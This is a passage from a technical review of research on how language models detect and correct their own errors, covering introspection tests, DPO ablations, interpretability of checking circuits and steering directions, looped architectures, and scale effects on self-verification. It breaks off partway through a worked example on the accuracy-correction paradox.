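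*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the concept test on open models, which let the researchers compare stages of training. They told the model that half the trials would contain an injection, and a judge model decided whether each response claimed to notice one. The detection and false-alarm rates correspond to the hit and false-alarm rates in the injected-error test. Averaged over 500 concepts, the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B had a detection rate of 38.2% with no false alarms. Its base model claimed to notice an injection in about 40% of injected trials but also in 42.3% of the others, so its claims did not indicate whether a concept had been injected.

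### The link to preference training

The researchers then tested public checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model and the SFT model both had high false-alarm rates, and the SFT model's detection rate was 11.5 points below its false-alarm rate. After preference training, false alarms fell to almost zero and the detection rate was 9.8 points above the false-alarm rate, which implies a detection rate of about 10%. The ability therefore appeared before the reinforcement learning that produced the final instruct model.

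The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt by reducing this loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

The better response is y_w and the worse one is y_l. The probabilities π come from the model in training, and π_ref from a frozen copy of it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change in the probabilities. The model and its copy are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The loss for SFT on the better responses has no term for the worse ones.

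To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers trained copies of the SFT checkpoint with LoRA, each on the same 5,000 pairs.

| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with better and worse swapped at random | +0.6 |
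| DPO with better and worse always swapped | −21.8 |
| SFT on the better responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the better responses with a KL penalty | −15.6 |

The ability depended on training the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, and the subject of the pairs mattered less. Removing any one subject still left a clear positive difference, and pairs about mathematics alone produced a difference of +7.8 points. DPO also produced the ability in the base model without any SFT (+8.4 points). Because the copies shared a starting point and data, these results are good evidence that contrastive training can cause the ability in Olmo.

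The negative scores may partly reflect incoherent output, because injections can make a model incoherent and the judge counted incoherent responses as failures to detect. The result also depended on β, with a difference of +14.4 points at β = 0.1 and −0.3 at β = 0.5.

DPO reproduced only a small part of the effect in Gemma. The best of three settings moved the base model from −2.7 to +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruct version. Google's post-training must include either something else that produces the effect or far more effective data.

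Other interventions suggest that post-training also keeps models from showing some of this ability. Removing an activation direction linked to refusals from Gemma's instruct version raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector inside the network raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. Models may learn to deny having internal states in the same training that teaches them to refuse requests, which would also explain why Lindsey's refusal-avoiding models did better.

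Noticing a foreign concept differs from noticing an arithmetic mistake, but preference training might still help explain why, in Kou and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Olmo 3 flagged planted errors more selectively after post-training. Testing the checkpoint between SFT and preference training would show whether it does.

### Whether models know anything specific to themselves

Even accurate confidence may reflect only how hard a question looks, which any capable model could judge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would get right. When given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness more accurately than Llama did. When given only the questions, the two were about equally accurate at predicting either model's correctness.

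Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion with 20 models and six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could solve a problem, then compared pairs of models. If models know their own abilities, then when one says yes and the other no, the first should be more likely to succeed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average relation between these answers and actual success was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.072 on MathBench, a set of mathematics problems. Among models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

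The MathBench result came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering. Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging an ability without using it, so they don't count this behavior. The exclusion matters less for self-correction, since a model that re-checks a step can redo the work.

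The models also did not use all the useful information available to them. On MathBench, GPT-4o's judgements over 20 samples predicted its correctness with an AUC of 0.630, while the average judgement of all the models reached 0.742. A simple classifier reached 0.703 using features of the question and of GPT-4o's written deliberation, such as counts of "maybe" and "wait". It scored 0.634 with the question alone, so the deliberation contained evidence about correctness. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it learned from examples of right and wrong answers and GPT-4o did not.

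Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reply that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal states or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual recall but none for mathematics.

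This subset may exaggerate the advantage. Another model's states partly reflect whether that model will succeed, which is misleading on questions chosen because the two models' results differ. The lack of an advantage in mathematics is also a limited finding, because the probes used the models' states at the end of the question, before any working, and could not detect errors made later in a solution.

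In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models predicted their own behaviour, such as a particular word of a future response or a choice in an ethical dilemma, better on average than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But a model can predict its answer without knowing whether that answer is right. For example, a model that always double-counts could correctly predict that it will answer 70 without knowing that 70 is wrong.

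These results are compatible, because models' internal states can contain some model-specific information about factual recall that their stated yes-or-no judgements do not express. In mathematics, the subject of most self-correction research, none of these studies found model-specific knowledge of correctness before the model starts on a problem.

### From monitoring to correction

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting confidence with correction. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always changed it, but only about a third of the new answers were right.

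The model's stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers it would reject, but not which of its changes to wrong answers would succeed (AUC 0.524). A probe on the model's internal state just after the answer did slightly better, at 0.614. The corresponding figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.774.

The researchers also tested whether that internal state affects error detection. Corrupting the answer in the model's input reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the state at the one position after the answer raised it to 0.89. Removing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. So the signal can drive detection, but the researchers did not test whether it causes successful repairs, and the task involved no reasoning trace. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on this signal partway through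 a solution, but they did not test such models.

No experiment has shown that training for calibration, accuracy prediction or introspective detection makes a model repair more of its errors during reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues found that a calibration prompt raised accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model fixed more mistakes or made fewer.

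## Attention heads, internal signals and model architecture

Kumaran and colleagues changed how well Gemma detected its errors by altering a single internal state. Their experiment does not show which parts of the network produce that state, or how it leads the model to re-check its answer. Other researchers have looked for those parts inside trained models.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's state separately. An activation direction is a pattern in these numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, or steer the model by adding or removing it. They can also ablate a head, usually by setting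 its output to zero, and see what changes.

### A checking circuit in a Countdown model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced almost the whole process by which a model checks its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards for correct answers and correct format, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. The training made the model's traces so uniform that every attempt ends in a verdict. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model marks failed attempts "(not 28)" and the successful one, 40 × 14 / 20, "(this works)". The first token after the opening bracket, "not" or "this", gives the verdict, so the researchers knew which token prediction to trace.

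Their results suggest the following steps:

1. The model writes the result of an attempt, such as 28.
2. Attention heads, mostly in the first half of the network, find an earlier copy of that number in the prompt, where it is the target.
3. The output of these heads activates feed-forward units in the second half of the network, which promote words such as "success" and "correct".
4. "This" becomes more probable than "not", and the model accepts the attempt.

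Thirty-three of the model's 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct. Lee and colleagues ablated these heads on 300 problems that the model had solved. The model still found the solutions, but it almost always failed to accept them and kept trying combinations. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" units. Ablating three heads in the same layer was enough to stop the model from accepting its solutions and cut the activity of most of those units to around zero.

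Switching off the "success" units directly had less effect. "This" became less probable but usually remained the most likely token, so the heads must also act through other parts of the network. Oddly, the check failed more often when the researchers also switched off the units that promote words such as "incorrect". They attribute this to the slightly negative output of inactive units in this network, which means that an inactive "incorrect" unit pushes weakly towards "success".

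The ablations show that the model needs these heads to recognise a right answer, but not that it needs them to recognise a wrong one. Without the heads it rejected everything, as if "not" were the default when there is no match. Countdown is also unusual because the prompt contains the number to check against. The prompt in the counting problem does not contain 60, so a head that looks for a matching number would not find one.

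At least part of this check seems to have existed before reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples in the same format, ablating the 33 heads disrupted its verdicts too. Ablating only the three heads had less effect than in the trained model, which suggests that training concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the check was spread across more heads. The researchers had to ablate 351 of its 1,920 heads to disrupt nearly every verdict. Even then, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first but recovered, writing for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works," so it must have another way of checking. Lee and colleagues say they found critical components, not a complete circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads picked out different subsets that also worked.

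### Checking before the sum is finished

Comparing two numbers in the text is easy but misses errors that are consistent with each other. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports this weakness in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short word problems with solutions and judged whether each solution was valid. A flawed solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The models correctly judged both the flawed and the sound version of a problem in about 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

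The researchers estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to these judgements and found that less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce them. The important components included attention heads they call consistency heads, which are in the lower and middle layers and respond when the digits of two numbers match.

When a solution gave 16 both times, the numbers matched and the models usually missed the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of these pairs correctly, although all four models could compute 5 + 8 correctly. When the researchers replaced the activity of six consistency heads with the same heads' activity on a solution whose numbers did not match, the model detected far more errors.

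The models calculated the correct sum too late to use it. A probe could read the sum only from layers above the consistency heads. The researchers therefore took the state from layer 22 at the first digit of "16", where the network predicts the next digit, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the others.

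Writing out a re-check might have the same effect. If a model redoes the sum later and writes "5 + 8 = 13", the result of its late layers becomes a token that its early layers can read, and a consistency head can compare 13 with the earlier 16. This could be one reason adding "Wait" helped the models in Tsui's tests, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not study reasoning traces, and their experiment covered only sums of two single-digit numbers in text supplied to the model.

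### Directions that trigger backtracking

A model also needs something to start the re-check. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for it in Llama 3.1-8B and the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. GPT-4o marked the backtracking in 300 traces from the fine-tuned model. The researchers ran these traces through both networks and calculated a direction in each:

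v = (mean state 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking) − (mean state overall)

Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as adding the fine-tuned model's own direction. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. But neither direction made the base model write these words. The base model's direction also did not directly promote "wait" as the next word, so it probably represents something more abstract. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected a new response to a signal the base model already had.

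What the signal represents is unknown. It was present in much of the text where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so it cannot be the whole trigger. Random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though less than the signal did. The researchers studied one pair of models and did not test whether the signal follows errors.

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that base models can also reflect on their work. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its own solutions. When the researchers gave it traces from a fine-tuned model, cut off just before the word "wait", it continued with a reflection in 18.6% of cases. Some of this increase may be imitation, because a base model tends to continue a text in the same style. Cutting the same traces at points where the fine-tuned model did not reflect would show how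 much of the increase depends on the reasoning just before "wait".

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a reflection direction by comparing states just before "wait" with states at the same punctuation marks elsewhere. Strengthening it in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled response length. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 57.7%, but adding "wait" and forcing the model to continue lowered it to 40.1%. Weakening the direction in DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shortened responses by about a third and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

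These results may be compatible with those of Ward and colleagues, who could not make a base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", while these results show gains in accuracy, which a model could improve by working in more detail without revising anything. The starting models also differ. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, a Qwen base model checked its work much more often than a Llama one, so the Qwen model may have had more of this behavior to strengthen.

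### Confidence as the trigger

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the trigger is partly a signal of how well the work is going. Earlier evidence for this was only correlational. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models gave lower probabilities to sentences containing self-reflection than to sentences restating the problem, but this could also be because new wording is harder to predict than repeated wording.

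Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, derived a direction for Qwen3-8B from a guessing game. In 300 synthetic conversations, a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether it has succeeded. For the first paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average state before the word that satisfied the rule from the average state after it.

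The resulting value axis, which was found without any mathematical errors, also worked on competition mathematics. Traces with backtracking had lower values than traces without it, and the value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high value made it backtrack less often.

The value axis clearly separated correct programs from the same programs with their lines shuffled, but it was worse at separating them from programs with logical bugs, which are more realistic mistakes. A model relying on this signal might therefore miss the errors that most need correcting.

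Training can also shift the signal for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one word over others. After training, the preferred word had the highest value of the available options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When 20 of these copies had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered towards high value. The researchers did not report whether the copies also re-checked less.

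In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer in its trace, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average internal state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. For comparison, they calculated a commitment direction from the difference between the internal states at a trace's final proposed answer and at its earlier ones.

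The table shows how much steering along each direction could change the models' behaviour, measured as the difference between steering up and steering down. The backtracking columns give the percentage-point change in the probability that the next token is a word such as "wait" or "but".

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
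|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, but the commitment direction hardly affected stated confidence. This is expected if confidence is one input to the choice between stopping and continuing. The effect does not depend on reinforcement learning, because it was just as strong in the distilled model, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

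Most of the re-checks that steering added or removed did not change the answer. Without steering, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average. Raising confidence partway through a trace removed about 4 proposals and 1,300 tokens, and lowering it added nearly 5 proposals and 2,500 tokens. Neither had much effect on accuracy. This suggests that the direction mainly controls how often a model confirms its work, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that over 90% of reflections confirm the previous answer.

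Stated confidence also correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped (0.15). The direction can therefore control stopping without being the main factor that normally determines it. Both 2026 studies derived their directions from post-trained models, so they do not show whether the signal Ward and colleagues found in the base model also exists in other model families.

### Learning when to use a skill

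If base models already contain the components for checking, post-training may mainly teach the models when to use them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by steering base models to behave like their reasoning versions.

They first sorted sentences from each reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, using a small network called a sparse autoencoder. For each kind, they trained a direction that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. The base model then wrote solutions by itself. Wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which direction to add. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed:

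Gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the nine pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Post-training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
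| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, the paper reports an average of 11%, but its individual results average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also changes the skills themselves.

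The controls show that the content of the directions mattered. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over two benchmarks. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the directions with random ones made the steered model perform worse than the base model.

However, the steered base model had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which processed every token and marked where its own output would have differed. These marks can reveal where a solution is going wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can carry out many of the steps when a stronger model selects the kind of step. It measured accuracy, not error correction.

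The difference between the training methods may also partly reflect writing style. Kou and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and its base model almost never write "wait", while the distilled model writes it regularly. A base model should be easier to steer towards a style it already has than towards one copied from DeepSeek-R1. Applying the steering method to a zero-RL model that often writes "wait", such as Olmo 3's, would help separate the effect of style from that of training method. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also come from limits in how they trained the directions.

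### Heads that emerge in post-training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematics dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and estimated every 100 steps which attention heads contributed to the model's reasoning. Under supervised fine-tuning, many new heads became active, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained active to the end. Under GRPO, fewer heads became active, and the set of active heads changed as the reward rose and fell.

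This fits the idea that fine-tuning adds new components while reinforcement learning adjusts existing ones. The pattern was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where many more heads became active after step 500 of GRPO, much as under fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a weaker starting model has more to learn.

Their method may also pick out heads that are involved in style. They found the heads by contrasting typical openings of a reasoning model's response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings from a model that does not write reasoning traces. A head that helps produce an informal opening could count as a reasoning head even if it contributes nothing to the solution.

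Park and colleagues ablated 5 to 10 of the new heads in two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. The table shows the scores before and after ablation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.0 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 16.6 | 18.6 → 17.1 | 66.2 → 59.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.0 → 53.3 | 43.3 → 46.6 | 35.3 → 35.8 | 81.9 → 78.3 |

The smaller model did worse on all four tests, but the larger one improved on three. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and several of these changes could be due to chance. In the smaller model, ablating heads that the researchers identified with trivia questions reduced every score to zero. A fall in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a head is specialised for reasoning, and these scores do not measure whether the heads help to correct errors.

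### What ablation and steering can establish

If a behaviour disappears when researchers ablate a component, the behaviour depended on that component in that setting. The component may still perform only one step of the process, like the heads that find the target in Countdown, or its removal may have damaged the network more generally. If the behaviour doesn't change, other components may be compensating for its loss.

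Steering shows that changing activations along a direction is enough to change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, since the added signal may be stronger than any the network produces by itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by moving a naturally occurring state, but they moved it to a layer where it would not normally occur.

Neither method shows which training stage produced a component. Lee and colleagues found that ablating the 33 heads disrupted the check in the base model as well as in the trained model. Had they tested only the trained model, the heads might have looked like a product of reinforcement learning. A component and its effect can also appear at different times. Ward and colleagues' direction existed before fine-tuning but triggered backtracking only afterwards. To find when a component formed, researchers would need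 to repeat the same test on successive checkpoints.

### Looped transformers

Bertolazzi and colleagues improved error detection by feeding a late state back into an early layer. A looped transformer does something similar by design, passing the state through the same layers several times before producing a token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines the basic form as:

h_0 = P(x)

h_{r+1} = F(h_r), for r = 0, …, R − 1

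y = G(h_R)

P turns the input x into an initial state, F is the block of layers that repeats R times, and G turns the final state into a prediction. F uses the same weights in every loop, so the model can do more computation without more parameters. Ordinary reasoning models do not seem to gain depth in this way. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the effective depth of reasoning models closely matches that of their base models, which implies that reasoning models improve by writing more, not by computing more per token.

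Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for self-correction between the loops of Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it with varying numbers of loops, so the researchers could read its current answer after each one. They gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and ran 30 loops, reordering the options 25 times. They counted backtracking when one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different answer later did the same and became the final answer.

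The model changed its favoured answer in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". The new answer was correct in 52% of these reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in those without. The 34% is probably a relative increase, since a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

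The reversals may not be corrections in the usual sense. An early loop could favour an answer because the model has not finished processing the question, and an ordinary transformer might show similar changes from layer to layer. The study did not include one for comparison. It also does not report how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Its breakdown of abandoned answers covers only the three wrong options, and the one closest in meaning to the question accounted for 72%. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but the chance rate with three options would be 33%.

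Some looped models revise their answers more explicitly. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes the Tiny Reasoning Model, a small network for puzzles that repeatedly updates both its internal state and its current answer. Another design stops when further loops no longer change the state, which can happen on a wrong answer as well as a right one.

According to *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), earlier research found that looped models trained from scratch nearly match deeper models on reasoning, but not on memorisation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes that running the loop N times during pretraining multiplies the computation by N. It therefore argues that looped models should also be compared with ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, and it proposes a training recipe on that basis. Cui and Ye's experiment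 matched neither data nor computation, so it can't show that looping causes better correction.

### Experts, diffusion and hybrid attention

Self-correction does not require one particular architecture. Olmo 3 passes every token through the same weights, DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero uses hybrid attention, yet all three re-check their work in writing. Because these models also differ in size, data and training, comparing them cannot show how architecture affects self-correction. None of the experiments discussed so far isolates the effect of mixture-of-experts layers, diffusion or hybrid attention on error correction while holding data and computation equal, so their possible advantages remain hypotheses.

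A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some experts could specialise in checking for errors, and researchers could test this by ablating them or changing the router's choices. An expert that is active when the model writes "wait" might only be processing that word, so they would need to measure whether the model still corrects its errors. Researchers comparing the model with an ordinary one would also have to specify what they hold equal. If both use the same computation per token, the mixture-of-experts model has more parameters in total, and any advantage could come from the knowledge stored in the extra parameters.

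An ordinary language model writes one token after another and can correct an earlier token only by adding more text. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or scrambled passage and fills it in over several steps, so in principle it can replace a wrong number where it stands. Many versions, however, cannot change a token once they have filled it in unless the method allows them to mask it again. Replacements leave no revision marker, so researchers would need to count them directly, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

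Hybrid attention combines ordinary attention with layers that use less computation by compressing the earlier text into a state of fixed size. This reduces the computation needed for long traces, which leaves more room for re-checking. But the compression could also make checking harder, because the Countdown heads and the consistency heads both work by finding an exact number earlier in the text. A hybrid model with too few ordinary attention layers might lose the digits it needs for the comparison. An injected-error test could measure this by varying the distance between the error and the number that exposes it, in hybrid and ordinary models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

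## Model size and training compute

Comparisons between architectures are difficult partly because "size" can mean several things, and the same ambiguity affects claims that self-correction improves with scale. Such claims may refer to any of four quantities:

- Total parameters are all the adjustable numbers in the network.
- Active parameters are the ones the network uses to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are a small part of the total.
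- Pretraining tokens measure how much text the base model learned from.
- RL steps count the updates to the model during reinforcement learning.

Different measures of size can rank the same models differently. The smaller of the two Ring-Zero models has 104 billion parameters but uses 7.4 billion per token, less than a quarter as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. RL steps also vary in compute. Ring-Zero's maximum response length doubled every 800 steps, so a late step could process up to 16 times as many tokens per response as an early one.

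### Ring-Zero at two sizes

Tang and colleagues applied the same first stage of zero-RL to two base models from one family.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 104 billion |
| Active parameters | 63 billion | 7.4 billion |
| RL steps | 3,600 | 5,200 |
| AIME 2024 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 63.5% |

The larger model learned more per step, but not necessarily more per unit of computation. It needs about 8.5 times as much computation per token. If responses had the same average length, its 3,600 steps used about six times as much computation as the smaller model's 5,200. The smaller model would have needed about 30,000 steps to use as much, and its accuracy after that many steps is unknown.

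Tang and colleagues also report that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure and verify its work, while the trillion-parameter model did both without one. They don't report how often either model verified its work, which limits this as evidence that size produces self-monitoring. Their only example of the larger model's self-verification is a trace about the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank. The model compares its result with a standard formula, rechecks an integral and finds that everything agrees, so the trace doesn't show it correcting an error.

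In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B learned to check their work without a special reward. Both are much smaller than the 104-billion-parameter model, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the whole reason that model needed one. Its pretraining data or the training recipe may also have contributed.

Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller base model on traces that the larger one produced after its first stage of RL. The smaller model then reached 86.2% on AIME 2024 and 77.2% on AIME 2025, which closed most of the gap between the two. It could evidently reason much better than it had learned to through its own RL. These results suggest that size helped RL discover good solutions, which a smaller model could then imitate. They support this claim better than Tang and colleagues' broader one, that massive size is a prerequisite for effective zero-RL.

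### The generation-verification gap

Size might also help because larger models are better judges of their own answers. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In Countdown, for example, checking an expression takes one calculation, while finding it may take many attempts. The generation-verification gap measures how much a model can gain from its own judgement:

Gap = average quality of the answers the model selects − average quality of all its answers

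Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, then reviews them all and accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap between that and its original 40% is 27 points. A stronger model gets 80 right and accepts 95% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 76 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers are right, but the gap is only 13 points.

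The stronger model is the better judge, but it has less room to improve. Selection gives it 63% of the possible improvement, compared with 44% for the weaker model. Whether the gap grows with ability therefore depends on whether researchers adjust for how much each model could improve. In experiments across several model families and tasks, one variant of the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

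The gap also exists outside mathematics. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two Qwen3 models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories. Selection helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than the 4-billion-parameter one, however many stories they chose from, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

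Results are less consistent across model families. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-verification was better in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion, but that a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion was less reliable than its size would suggest. The paper concludes that reliability did not simply rise with parameter count.

Training methods that rely on a model's own verification give indirect evidence. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models generated eight solutions per problem, verified them and were then trained on the resulting data. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 0.6-billion-parameter one in mathematics (4.6 points against 3.2) and coding (5.0 against 2.1), but less in science (2.7 against 4.4). The RL method in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which uses verification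 to filter out errors, raised single-attempt accuracy in Qwen models of every size tested. With several attempts per problem, the gains were clearer at 4 and 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, where scores fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks.

*ScRPO* (2025) comes closer to measuring correction, because its reward depends on turning wrong solutions into right ones. The reward rose during training in distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and rose more in the larger one. The paper attributes this difference to a greater capacity for revision, but a larger model is also more likely to solve a failed problem by starting again.

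Even a large gap doesn't guarantee self-correction. To correct an error within a solution, a model has to start checking, find the error and then write a better answer, whereas a model that selects among finished answers already has a better one available.

### The accuracy-correction paradox

A more accurate model does not always correct a larger share of its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked them to review their incorrect solutions.

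| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Errors corrected in one review | Errors corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 90 of 148 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 114 of 168 (68%) |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. The result for a single review could easily be due to chance. If DeepSeek-Chat's true correction rate were 28%, the combined rate for the other two models, it would still correct five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight. The difference after three rounds is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

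The experiment compares the models by accuracy rather than size because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their models. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, but the same pattern would not be surprising in newer ones, because a stronger model's remaining errors tend to be harder. Li also suggests this explanation. About 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. DeepSeek-Chat's errors more often involved misunderstanding the problem or faulty logic. The models classified their own errors, so these percentages are uncertain.

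A stronger model can correct a larger share of every kind of error than a weaker model does and still correct a smaller share of its errors overall. Suppose two models each attempt 1,000 problems and make two kinds of error, calculation slips and misunderstandings of the question. Neither model changes any right answers.

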